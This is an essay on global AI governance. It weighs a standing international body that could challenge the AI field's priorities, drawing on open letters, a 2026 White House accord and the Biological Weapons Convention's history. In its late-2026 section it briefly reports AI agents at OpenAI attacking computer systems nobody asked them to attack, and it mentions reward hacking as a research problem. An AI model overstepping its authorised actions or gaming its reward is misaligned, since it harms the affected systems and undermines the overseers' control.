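# Permanent independent oversight bodies for global AI governance: how one could challenge the AI community's own priorities

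## Who sets priorities in AI, and who checks them

A permanent independent oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international institution with a lasting mandate to monitor AI development, and independent enough of developers to criticise them. Most proposals would have such bodies judge whether AI is safe or whether developers obey rules. A less familiar task is to question the choices researchers and companies make about which problems to work on, fund or leave alone. As of December 2026, no international body has that task. Whether one should have it depends first on who makes those choices now.

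### The AI community and its priorities

The AI community consists of the companies, academic researchers, safety researchers and funders who together decide what AI work gets done. Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of them work inside the companies, and some work in universities and nonprofits. The community's priorities are what it chooses to study, build, fund and treat as urgent, and what it leaves out. The omissions are harder to see because people rarely announce that they have decided not to study something.

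Companies, not a committee, set many of the priorities in AI. The most influential are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to the annual *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). A few executives can therefore change what a large part of the field does next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. No law required the delay or would have prevented the company from speeding up.

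AI companies turn strategy into research by deciding how to allocate computing power. Training a new model, serving customers and running experiments all use the same stock of specialised chips, so giving one team more computing time usually leaves another with less. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which compounds to about 36-fold in three years. Few university departments can keep up with that, and many academics who want to study the largest models depend on whatever access a company offers. The developers of the most capable systems also increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what they have been working on.

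The group that sets AI priorities is also geographically narrow. The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries, according to a UN expert report cited by GDN Online. Of the countries that took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

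Outside the companies, grants determine much of what AI researchers work on. Government agencies and foundations publish calls listing the topics they want to support, and researchers who need money for students and computing write proposals that fit. Conferences also influence which topics researchers choose. At big ones such as NeurIPS and ICML, other researchers in the field review the submissions, and hiring committees look at who got papers in, so young researchers have good reason to pick topics that reviewers already recognise. The field's priorities emerge as researchers respond sensibly to funders and reviewers, and nobody needs to act in bad faith for this to happen.

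Researchers sometimes write their priorities down. In 2016, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper sets out five problems, including how to keep a system from collecting its reward by a trick and how to supervise a system when people have time to check only a little of its work. An agreed agenda like this helps newcomers find useful work, but insiders write it, and a topic that none of them studies may be left out.

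### Four jobs for an international body

An international body could do at least four jobs in such a field, and it helps to keep them apart.

An oversight body can assess evidence, which means reading the research, judging how solid it is and reporting what scientists know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate. For AI, twenty-eight countries agreed at a 2023 summit in Britain to commission an expert report on the state of the science, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The UN now has its own panel of 40 experts, the UN AI Panel. Under the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel must synthesise "existing research" in a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Because it works from existing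 research, it has little to synthesise on a question if nobody has funded work on it, and can at best point out the gap.

Many organisations already set standards for AI, meaning they write down how people ought to build, test or use it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has its AI Principles. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The G7 governments have issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, and the standards organisations ISO and IEC write technical norms. None of these texts binds a company by itself.

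A compliance check establishes whether someone has kept an existing rule. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this for nuclear material, and in spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a similar agency for the most powerful AI. Nobody does it for AI worldwide. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mapped existing international efforts against eight possible functions and listed none under monitoring compliance. The checks that have appeared since are regional, national or by invitation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, carries fines but is the law of only one bloc. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes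 the evaluators' role as verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether its models behave as intended.

A challenge to priorities is a reasoned public objection to what a field is working on or neglecting, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Suppose every frontier developer passed every required test, but hardly anybody studied whether the models were safe for people who speak Caribbean creoles. An inspector would have no violation to report, but someone whose job was to challenge priorities could object to the neglect and ask the developers and funders to explain it.

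No institution is clearly responsible for challenging the AI community's priorities. This task is not among the eight functions that Ho and colleagues list, which range from safety research to control over inputs such as chips. Nor is it among the four that the Carnegie Endowment gives: scientific understanding, common standards, shared benefits and collective security. Ho and colleagues warn that frontier development "may not focus on global needs". They suggest wider access and perhaps new systems for underserved communities, but they do not propose that anyone question the developers' choices. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and a fourth at OpenAI. This doesn't make their list wrong, but it does mean that members of the AI community helped to write it. Journalists, campaigners and dissenting academics regularly challenge the field's priorities, but no company or funder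 has to answer them.

### Two weapons treaties

The AI field has very little experience with standing bodies, meaning institutions whose mandate, staff, budget and calendar continue when their members change, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Writers on AI governance have often drawn on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and records the common objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons face much the same objection, but they also allow a comparison between a ban with inspectors and one without, since governments created an inspectorate only for the chemical weapons ban.

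The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it has no inspectorate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they hold. A permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), implements the treaty and employs inspectors. One member state can also demand an inspection of another at short notice. This is called a "challenge inspection", but it checks compliance with the treaty and does not challenge what chemists choose to study.

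### The situation in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the field was moving too fast. On 12 September Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents in an incident at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. A second round of appeals, for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, followed on 30 November and included OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. By then, VandeHei and Allen observed, the September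 appeal had produced no new laws. The heads of Nvidia and Meta disagreed with it and wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that a week before the second round, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight. Almost all of these requests concern how fast and how safely companies build frontier models, and they hardly address what else the field might work on.

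### The argument in five premises

The case for a standing body that challenges priorities rests on five premises. Each of them is contested.

1. *The field's priorities can diverge from the public interest.* Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". A sceptic can point out that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, which suggests that developers are building something the public wants.

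2. *The field does not reliably correct itself.* Here the best-known dissent comes from a developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also grants that competition can drive a race to the bottom, and wants legislation as well.

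3. *One-off statements cannot correct it.* The September appeal is awkward evidence for both sides. Altman agreed with it within hours, so a single essay plainly moved somebody. Eleven weeks later there was still no real enforcement.

4. *A standing body could correct it.* Carnegie Endowment doubts that any one global body could handle AI at all, given how many problems the technology raises, how varied the actors are and how badly the major powers get on, and expects a patchwork of overlapping institutions. There is a simpler worry too. If the body's main instrument is a public objection, the people it criticises may just ignore it.

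5. *The body's benefits would exceed its costs, and it would do better than the alternatives.* David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, has attacked Amodei's plan for legislation as "regulatory capture", on the grounds that big labs can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. Critics could say the same of any duty to answer an international body. Such a body would also need expert staff, and Ho and colleagues already doubted, in discussing a joint international safety project, that it was worth taking safety researchers away from the frontier labs. As for alternatives, Amodei looks first to national law, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development followed by an international deal to slow down.

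The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

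## What open letters and lists of signatories can and cannot do

The premise that one-off statements cannot correct the AI community's priorities is the easiest of the five to test, because people in AI have signed many statements and enough time has passed to see what effects they had.

A signatory list, such as an open letter or a voluntary pledge, is a statement that its organisers publish with the names of those who agree with it. The signatories have no mandate to speak for anyone else. Signing gives them no staff to pursue the demand and no access to information that a company keeps private. Some lists have an organisation behind them that campaigns for years, but the signatories have agreed only to the text. If the facts change, the organisers can't revise the text without asking everybody to sign again. Above all, the people the signatories address have no obligation to answer.

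### What the main AI lists asked for, and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 people signed within days, and the total eventually passed 30,000. They asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No major lab paused and no government intervened. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company less than four months later. The signatories also made a lesser request, for independent experts to audit the labs' safety protocols. Several big developers agreed to hire auditors in 2026, but that was three and a half years after the letter and followed some serious security incidents, so the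 letter probably deserves little of the credit.

That May, the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people initially signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement called for no particular action, so there was nothing specific to comply with. About a week later, Britain announced the first international summit on AI safety. The statement may not have prompted this, because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had already met the heads of the same three companies a few days before it came out.

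In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The statement called for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 800 people signed at launch, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and over 100,000 had signed by the end of the year. The three chief executives who had signed the sentence on extinction did not sign this statement. No government has enacted the ban.

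In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design new proteins published a set of commitments about their own conduct, and the number of signatories later passed 170. Their main practical promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. That is a sensible place for a safeguard, because a protein design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein. It was also an easy promise, since most large suppliers already screened orders. The signatories appointed nobody to check whether they kept it. They also declared that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design far outweigh the potential harm, which is a judgement by the people building the tools.

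The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a better test than any of these because it set a deadline. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that must never be allowed, and to enforce them robustly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, according to CeSIA's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The totals have since passed 300 and 90, according to the campaign's website (CeSIA and The Future Society, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*).

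The organisers also suggested that states endorse a few initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at the UN's dialogue on AI in July, so that a General Assembly resolution or a group of ministers could open the way to treaty negotiations by December. In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and involved diplomats from more than twenty. Some officials took up the cause. In early September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported. Two weeks later the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's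 *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and more than 27 heads of state and government backed it within days. The leaders wanted mandatory testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The appeals continued in late 2026. On 24 September CeSIA, The Future Society and a partner organisation recalled the deadline in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and urged governments to open negotiations "now". That same week Trump told the General Assembly that his government would not join any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. In November six countries and ten companies signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting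 President Macron hosted. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Neither the United States nor China signed. By early December governments had agreed on no general set of red lines, and Guterres had just asked them for a risk framework within another year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor, whom the UN must appoint, will have to pursue that request.

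The campaign also shows why a list is hard to revise. At launch the organisers gave eight examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. CeSIA and The Future Society now give ten, having added children's safety and mass persuasion. The signatories never agreed to either set, because the text they signed names no specific red line. The organisers warn that their explanations may not match every signatory's views.

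### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Musk, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The most powerful companies in AI made this pledge in front of a government that could regulate them. Each company promised robust internal controls on its models, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

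The accord had no dates either until December, when a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies and agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold its first board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Still, the accord became more specific once someone was responsible for following it up and could call a meeting.

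A task force like this is a poor substitute for an independent body. It answers to a president who describes AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. It follows up only on what the companies promised, and the companies hire the auditors. AI Safety Connect argues that auditors should choose what to test and be free to publish what they find. The accord also gives no one the task of asking what the six companies neglect.

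Companies can also choose which promises to make. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, while Microsoft did the reverse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in both cities.

### The best case for lists

Lists of signatories are faster and cheaper to produce than treaties. A small nonprofit can publish one without anybody's permission, although it takes longer than people expect. In a discussion below CeSIA's announcement, one of the Red Lines organisers recalled that some of the team had hoped to finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it took seven months. The campaign got about 300 media mentions, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented it to the UN Security Council in the week of its launch.

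Lists also show people that others share their worry. A researcher who privately thinks the field is heading somewhere dangerous may keep quiet if nobody senior seems to agree. Once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three labs had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, a junior employee could raise it in a meeting without sounding like a crank. An anonymous poll does this less well because it doesn't show who shares the worry. Signing as a group also gives some protection to employees, few of whom would want to send such a letter alone. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a contract with the US military. According to CeSIA and The Future Society, over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own firms to keep the same limits.

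A bolder claim is that lists of signatories lead to institutions. The classic example is the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in which eleven prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, warned in 1955 that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's survival. Project Syndicate's *AI's Pugwash Moment* recounts how, two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. That meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control privately. The organization shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize and still exists.

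So a list can lead to a lasting institution, but the manifesto also had a plan, money and staff behind it, which a list of signatories alone lacks. Its text explicitly invited scientists to hold a conference, which the AI lists of 2023 did not. An industrialist, Cyrus Eaton, paid for the first meeting and lent his house. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had signed the manifesto, then served as secretary-general for sixteen years. Even then, the effects are hard to measure. Historians often credit Pugwash with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but Vignard (2018) acknowledges in *Manifestos and open letters* that many people would say the manifesto itself did little for disarmament. Hindsight also affects the comparison, since people remember the manifesto partly because Pugwash followed, and have forgotten plenty of other appeals.

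The record on autonomous weapons is less encouraging. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. More than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. It is hard to credit the letter with this agreement, because the UN talks had already begun in 2014, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Governments put the talks on a more formal footing in 2017, and that August AI researchers and company founders sent the convention's members another letter, nine years before the Geneva agreement.

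The agreement is also modest. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Campaigners had wanted more. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding instrument at a forum in New York that September. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

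The letters may have added pressure at useful moments, but the convention's members kept meeting whether or not autonomous weapons were in the news, and a scheduled review conference gave them an occasion to decide. Vignard had argued in 2018 that scientists were making too little use of these meetings. Few national delegations included anyone with technical expertise in AI, and few scientists came, although the convention is unusually open to outside observers. Diplomats can easily dismiss a letter as advocacy, but a researcher at the meeting can explain to them why a system that works in the laboratory might fail in an unfamiliar environment.

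### A borderline case: the 2026 Asilomar process

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, gathered more than 100 experts to discuss how AI could affect nuclear and biological security. They came from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry. The organisers named the project after the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA. The 2026 conference's secretariat later published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help govern risks in advance.

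Like an open letter, the principles bind nobody, but the organisers also have a secretariat and plan a second conference for April 2027 with two partners, one of them the UN's disarmament research institute. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) cites Pugwash as the organisers' inspiration and describes a "missing standing forum" in which developers, governments and security experts could pool their knowledge before a crisis. It reports that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed an ongoing process.

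The Asilomar process also comes closer than most lists to challenging the field's priorities. Shaw and colleagues argue that the debate has clustered around two scenarios. In one, humanity loses control of AI or dies out. In the other, a terrorist group or a weak state uses AI to build a weapon it could not otherwise have built. They think most of the nuclear and biological risk may lie elsewhere. For instance, AI could help a technically advanced country past the last obstacles to a bomb, or lead a nuclear-armed government to believe it has a brief chance to strike first. This is a good objection to what people treat as urgent, but no developer has to answer it. Shaw and colleagues concede that many firms and investors don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility, and say the next phase must reach beyond people who are already convinced. For now the process is a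 conference with a follow-up date, and it would need a lasting mandate and budget to become a standing body.

### Who drafts and who signs

A list of signatories is a poor guide to opinion in the field, because organisers decide whom to invite and the list doesn't show how many people they asked. The Red Lines campaign, for example, asks for signatures from people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and reviews each submission before publishing the name. Organisers have good reasons to be selective, since pranksters added false names to the 2023 pause letter and diplomats pay more attention to Nobel laureates than to strangers. But a survey is a better measure of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers surveyed were divided, with between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, giving at least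 a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The same people also sign repeatedly, so ten lists with overlapping names are much weaker evidence than ten independent groups reaching the same view. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, published a declaration on AI in March 2026 with 16 signatories, at least seven of whom also signed the Red Lines call. Hinton and Bengio signed that call, the sentence on extinction and the statement on superintelligence.

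The need for signatures then shapes the text. Suppose a draft has ten clauses, and each one independently puts off a tenth of the people asked. Only about 35% will accept the whole draft, compared with 90% for a draft with one such clause. Organisers who want a long list therefore cut whatever divides people. The Red Lines organisers did this knowingly when they decided not to centre the call on extinction. CeSIA explained that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The statement they helped to publish a year later was much more specific, with demands for limits on AI that improves itself and for an independent authority with the power to enforce rules. Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. That is early to judge, and the campaign was smaller, but a shorter list than Red Lines had is what one would expect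 for a more specific text.

Open letters are especially likely to leave out objections to the signatories' own work. The Red Lines list includes OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security, and both could sign without changing their own work because the call is addressed to governments. A call for OpenAI to move a third of its computing power to a neglected problem would have been much harder for them to sign. Drafters also tend to write about the problems they already work on. The Red Lines text does not mention access to computing, but when leaders met in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have basic computing power, according to Xinhua.

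Outsiders and dissenters can use open letters and signed statements to question the AI field's priorities. The declaration in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) calls for a broader idea of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects, and it treats data centres' use of water and electricity as an urgent problem. Within days of the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research it had cited, published a statement objecting that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future dangers and passed over harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. This was a reasoned public challenge to safety campaigners' priorities, but neither the campaigners nor the companies had any duty to reply.

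## What makes a body permanent: lessons from the Biological Weapons Convention

A standing body can outlast its founders because of routine arrangements for money, staff and meetings. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a useful case because governments adopted a sweeping ban with almost none of these and have spent much of the time since trying to add them.

Permanence has six parts. The BWC had very little of them when it came into force in 1975:

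| Part | What it means | The BWC in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate that does not lapse | The body continues unless someone decides to end it | The ban had no end date, but there was no body to carry it out |
| A secretariat | Permanent staff work between meetings | None |
| An assured budget | Money arrives on a schedule, and no single payer can stop it | None |
| A fixed calendar | Meetings take place without anyone having to call them | One review conference, after five years |
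| Institutional memory | Records and experienced people show newcomers what the body did before, and why | Nobody had the job of keeping it |
| A way to update the rules | Members can adapt the rules as technology changes | Amendments bound only the states that accepted them |

### Why the ban had no inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. British officials didn't believe that anyone could verify such a ban with the technology of the time, since equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Verification also seemed less pressing after President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, having concluded that they had little military value. The Soviet Union, which routinely resisted foreign inspectors, accepted a separate treaty in 1971.

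The Biological Weapons Convention has only fifteen articles. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, which originally included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

The drafters did handle new technology well. The treaty bans any biological agent or toxin unless someone holds it for a peaceful purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that use. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of analyst Richard Guthrie's long series of reports from the talks, points out that this covers germs nobody has yet discovered. A rule that names a particular technology goes out of date much faster. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI, for example, set its limit at GPT-4, which many ordinary models have since overtaken.

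### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a leak from the plant, but the BWC gave nobody the right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The dispute remained unresolved until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city. The team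 later published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

By then defectors had exposed the wider programme. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty came into force. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992.

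### The failed protocol

In 1991 BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether anyone could verify the ban. The experts studied 21 possible measures, from written declarations to on-site inspections. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some could be useful, especially in combination. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) still cites this finding against countries that call the treaty unverifiable, although the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme.

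A special conference in 1994 then created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol. By 2001 its chairman had produced a draft of some 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to some of them, and created an international organisation to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiation stopped.

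The Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, but no one has abolished it. When BWC members set up new talks in 2022, they agreed that the talks were "without prejudice" to the group's 1994 mandate, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the phrase. The group therefore has a mandate that doesn't lapse, but no meetings, staff or money to carry it out.

### Three people in Geneva

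In 2006 members finally created a small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, with three full-time staff. It organises meetings, collects members' yearly declarations about their laboratories, and advises governments that ask, but it can't inspect anything. In 2022 members added a fourth post, but only for 2023 to 2027. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft would make that post permanent and expand the unit to seven staff. In February 2026 delegates approved a version of the draft's paragraph on the unit with the number of staff left blank.

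The convention's budget is similarly small. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put it at $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The OPCW, the chemical weapons body, employs about 500 people. The BWC's staff also cannot count on governments to pay what they owe, since the October draft includes payment plans for those that are three or more years behind. Increasing the budget is hard too. CBW Events reported that when delegates discussed a separate fund for international cooperation, they heard that a budget set by consensus would almost certainly be low.

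Even a tiny secretariat helps preserve institutional memory. In August 2026 delegates came across an old request that members report "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. People who had attended the earlier conferences knew that it meant every two years, and a 2018 document from the support unit confirmed it. But staff and papers can't fully make up for turnover among diplomats. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works. CBW Events observed that by February 2026 routine changes of posting had left perhaps a handful of those diplomats in the room, and some of the speeches about scientific advice were worse as a result.

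### The talks since 2022

Attitudes to verification had shifted by the ninth review conference in 2022. CBW Events noted that the United States, which had ended the earlier negotiation, had proposed a new working group. The conference created one, gave it fifteen days of meetings a year for four years, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group was to consider seven topics, including verification, and recommend how to set up two mechanisms, one for international cooperation and one for scientific advice.

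The advisory mechanism would be the BWC's first standing source of scientific advice. Under the October 2025 draft, every member state could send one expert to a large review group, and a committee of up to 25 would be drawn from it to write reports. Temporary groups could study narrow questions. The experts would serve three-year terms, renewable once and staggered so that they would not all leave together. They could not decide policy. Specialists in rival countries support the general idea. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which asks governments to consider expert scientific support for the BWC, is backed by Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and St Petersburg State University.

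Diplomats argued for months over whether the experts should report to the annual meeting or only to the review conference, which takes place every five years. British delegates objected in August 2026 that saving up five years of reports would seriously undermine the advice, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Delegates settled the next day on yearly reports to member states, with a compilation for each review conference. The five-year cycle could also delay the reforms. The working group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned that if the 2027 review conference only started a process, members might have to wait until 2032 to put it into effect.

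Verification has made the least progress. The working group's main proposal is to set up another working group to develop verification measures and consider whether the BWC needs a dedicated organisation. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system, but gave no details of how it would work. AI could plausibly help to search shipping records, satellite images and scientific papers for signs of a hidden programme. But people would still have to choose the data, run the system and visit any site it flagged, and the BWC has nobody to do this. Meanwhile, American delegates in Geneva questioned wording about legally binding measures and proposed confining verification to the treaty's first two articles.

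By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to the support unit's count in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because the agreement on each paragraph holds only if members adopt the whole report, and delegates had left the hardest paragraphs until last. In a message to the working group's tenth and final session, which opened on 7 December 2026, Guterres said that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

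### How one state can block an institution

BWC members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal by objecting. The clearest recent case came in December 2024, when Meyer, who had told delegates that they needed something to "break the logjam once and for all", proposed setting up both mechanisms at once with provisional mandates. Members would have called a special conference to establish them, and could have learned from the mechanisms while negotiating the other issues. One state objected, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so the conference didn't take place, and two years later neither mechanism exists.

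One state can also block decisions much smaller than creating an institution. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for the annual three-day meeting. They failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and adopted their final report on the first day, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records. The report doesn't name the objectors, but under the consensus rule one would have been enough. In August 2026 Russia's delegates withheld agreement from a sentence about a list of replacement experts. They stated no objection to the sentence, but wanted other delegations to accept a different paragraph first.

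Like Russia, Iran has objected to parts of the draft, and the United States was the only country to refuse wording on regional and gender balance among the experts. Any government can hold up a paragraph it accepts in order to get another it wants, and once one government does this, the others have good reason to do the same.

The BWC's rules allow votes. CBW Events explains that members have never taken one because most governments worry about being in the minority next time. There is also a reasonable argument for consensus. A majority could vote to create an inspectorate, but it couldn't make the United States or Russia pay for it or open their laboratories to it, and a biological weapons body without them would fail to serve much of its purpose. This argument is strongest for bodies that need access to a country's territory, and much weaker for a body that publishes scientific advice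 or objections, which can do most of its work from public information even if a large country doesn't take part.

### The dispute over the lesson

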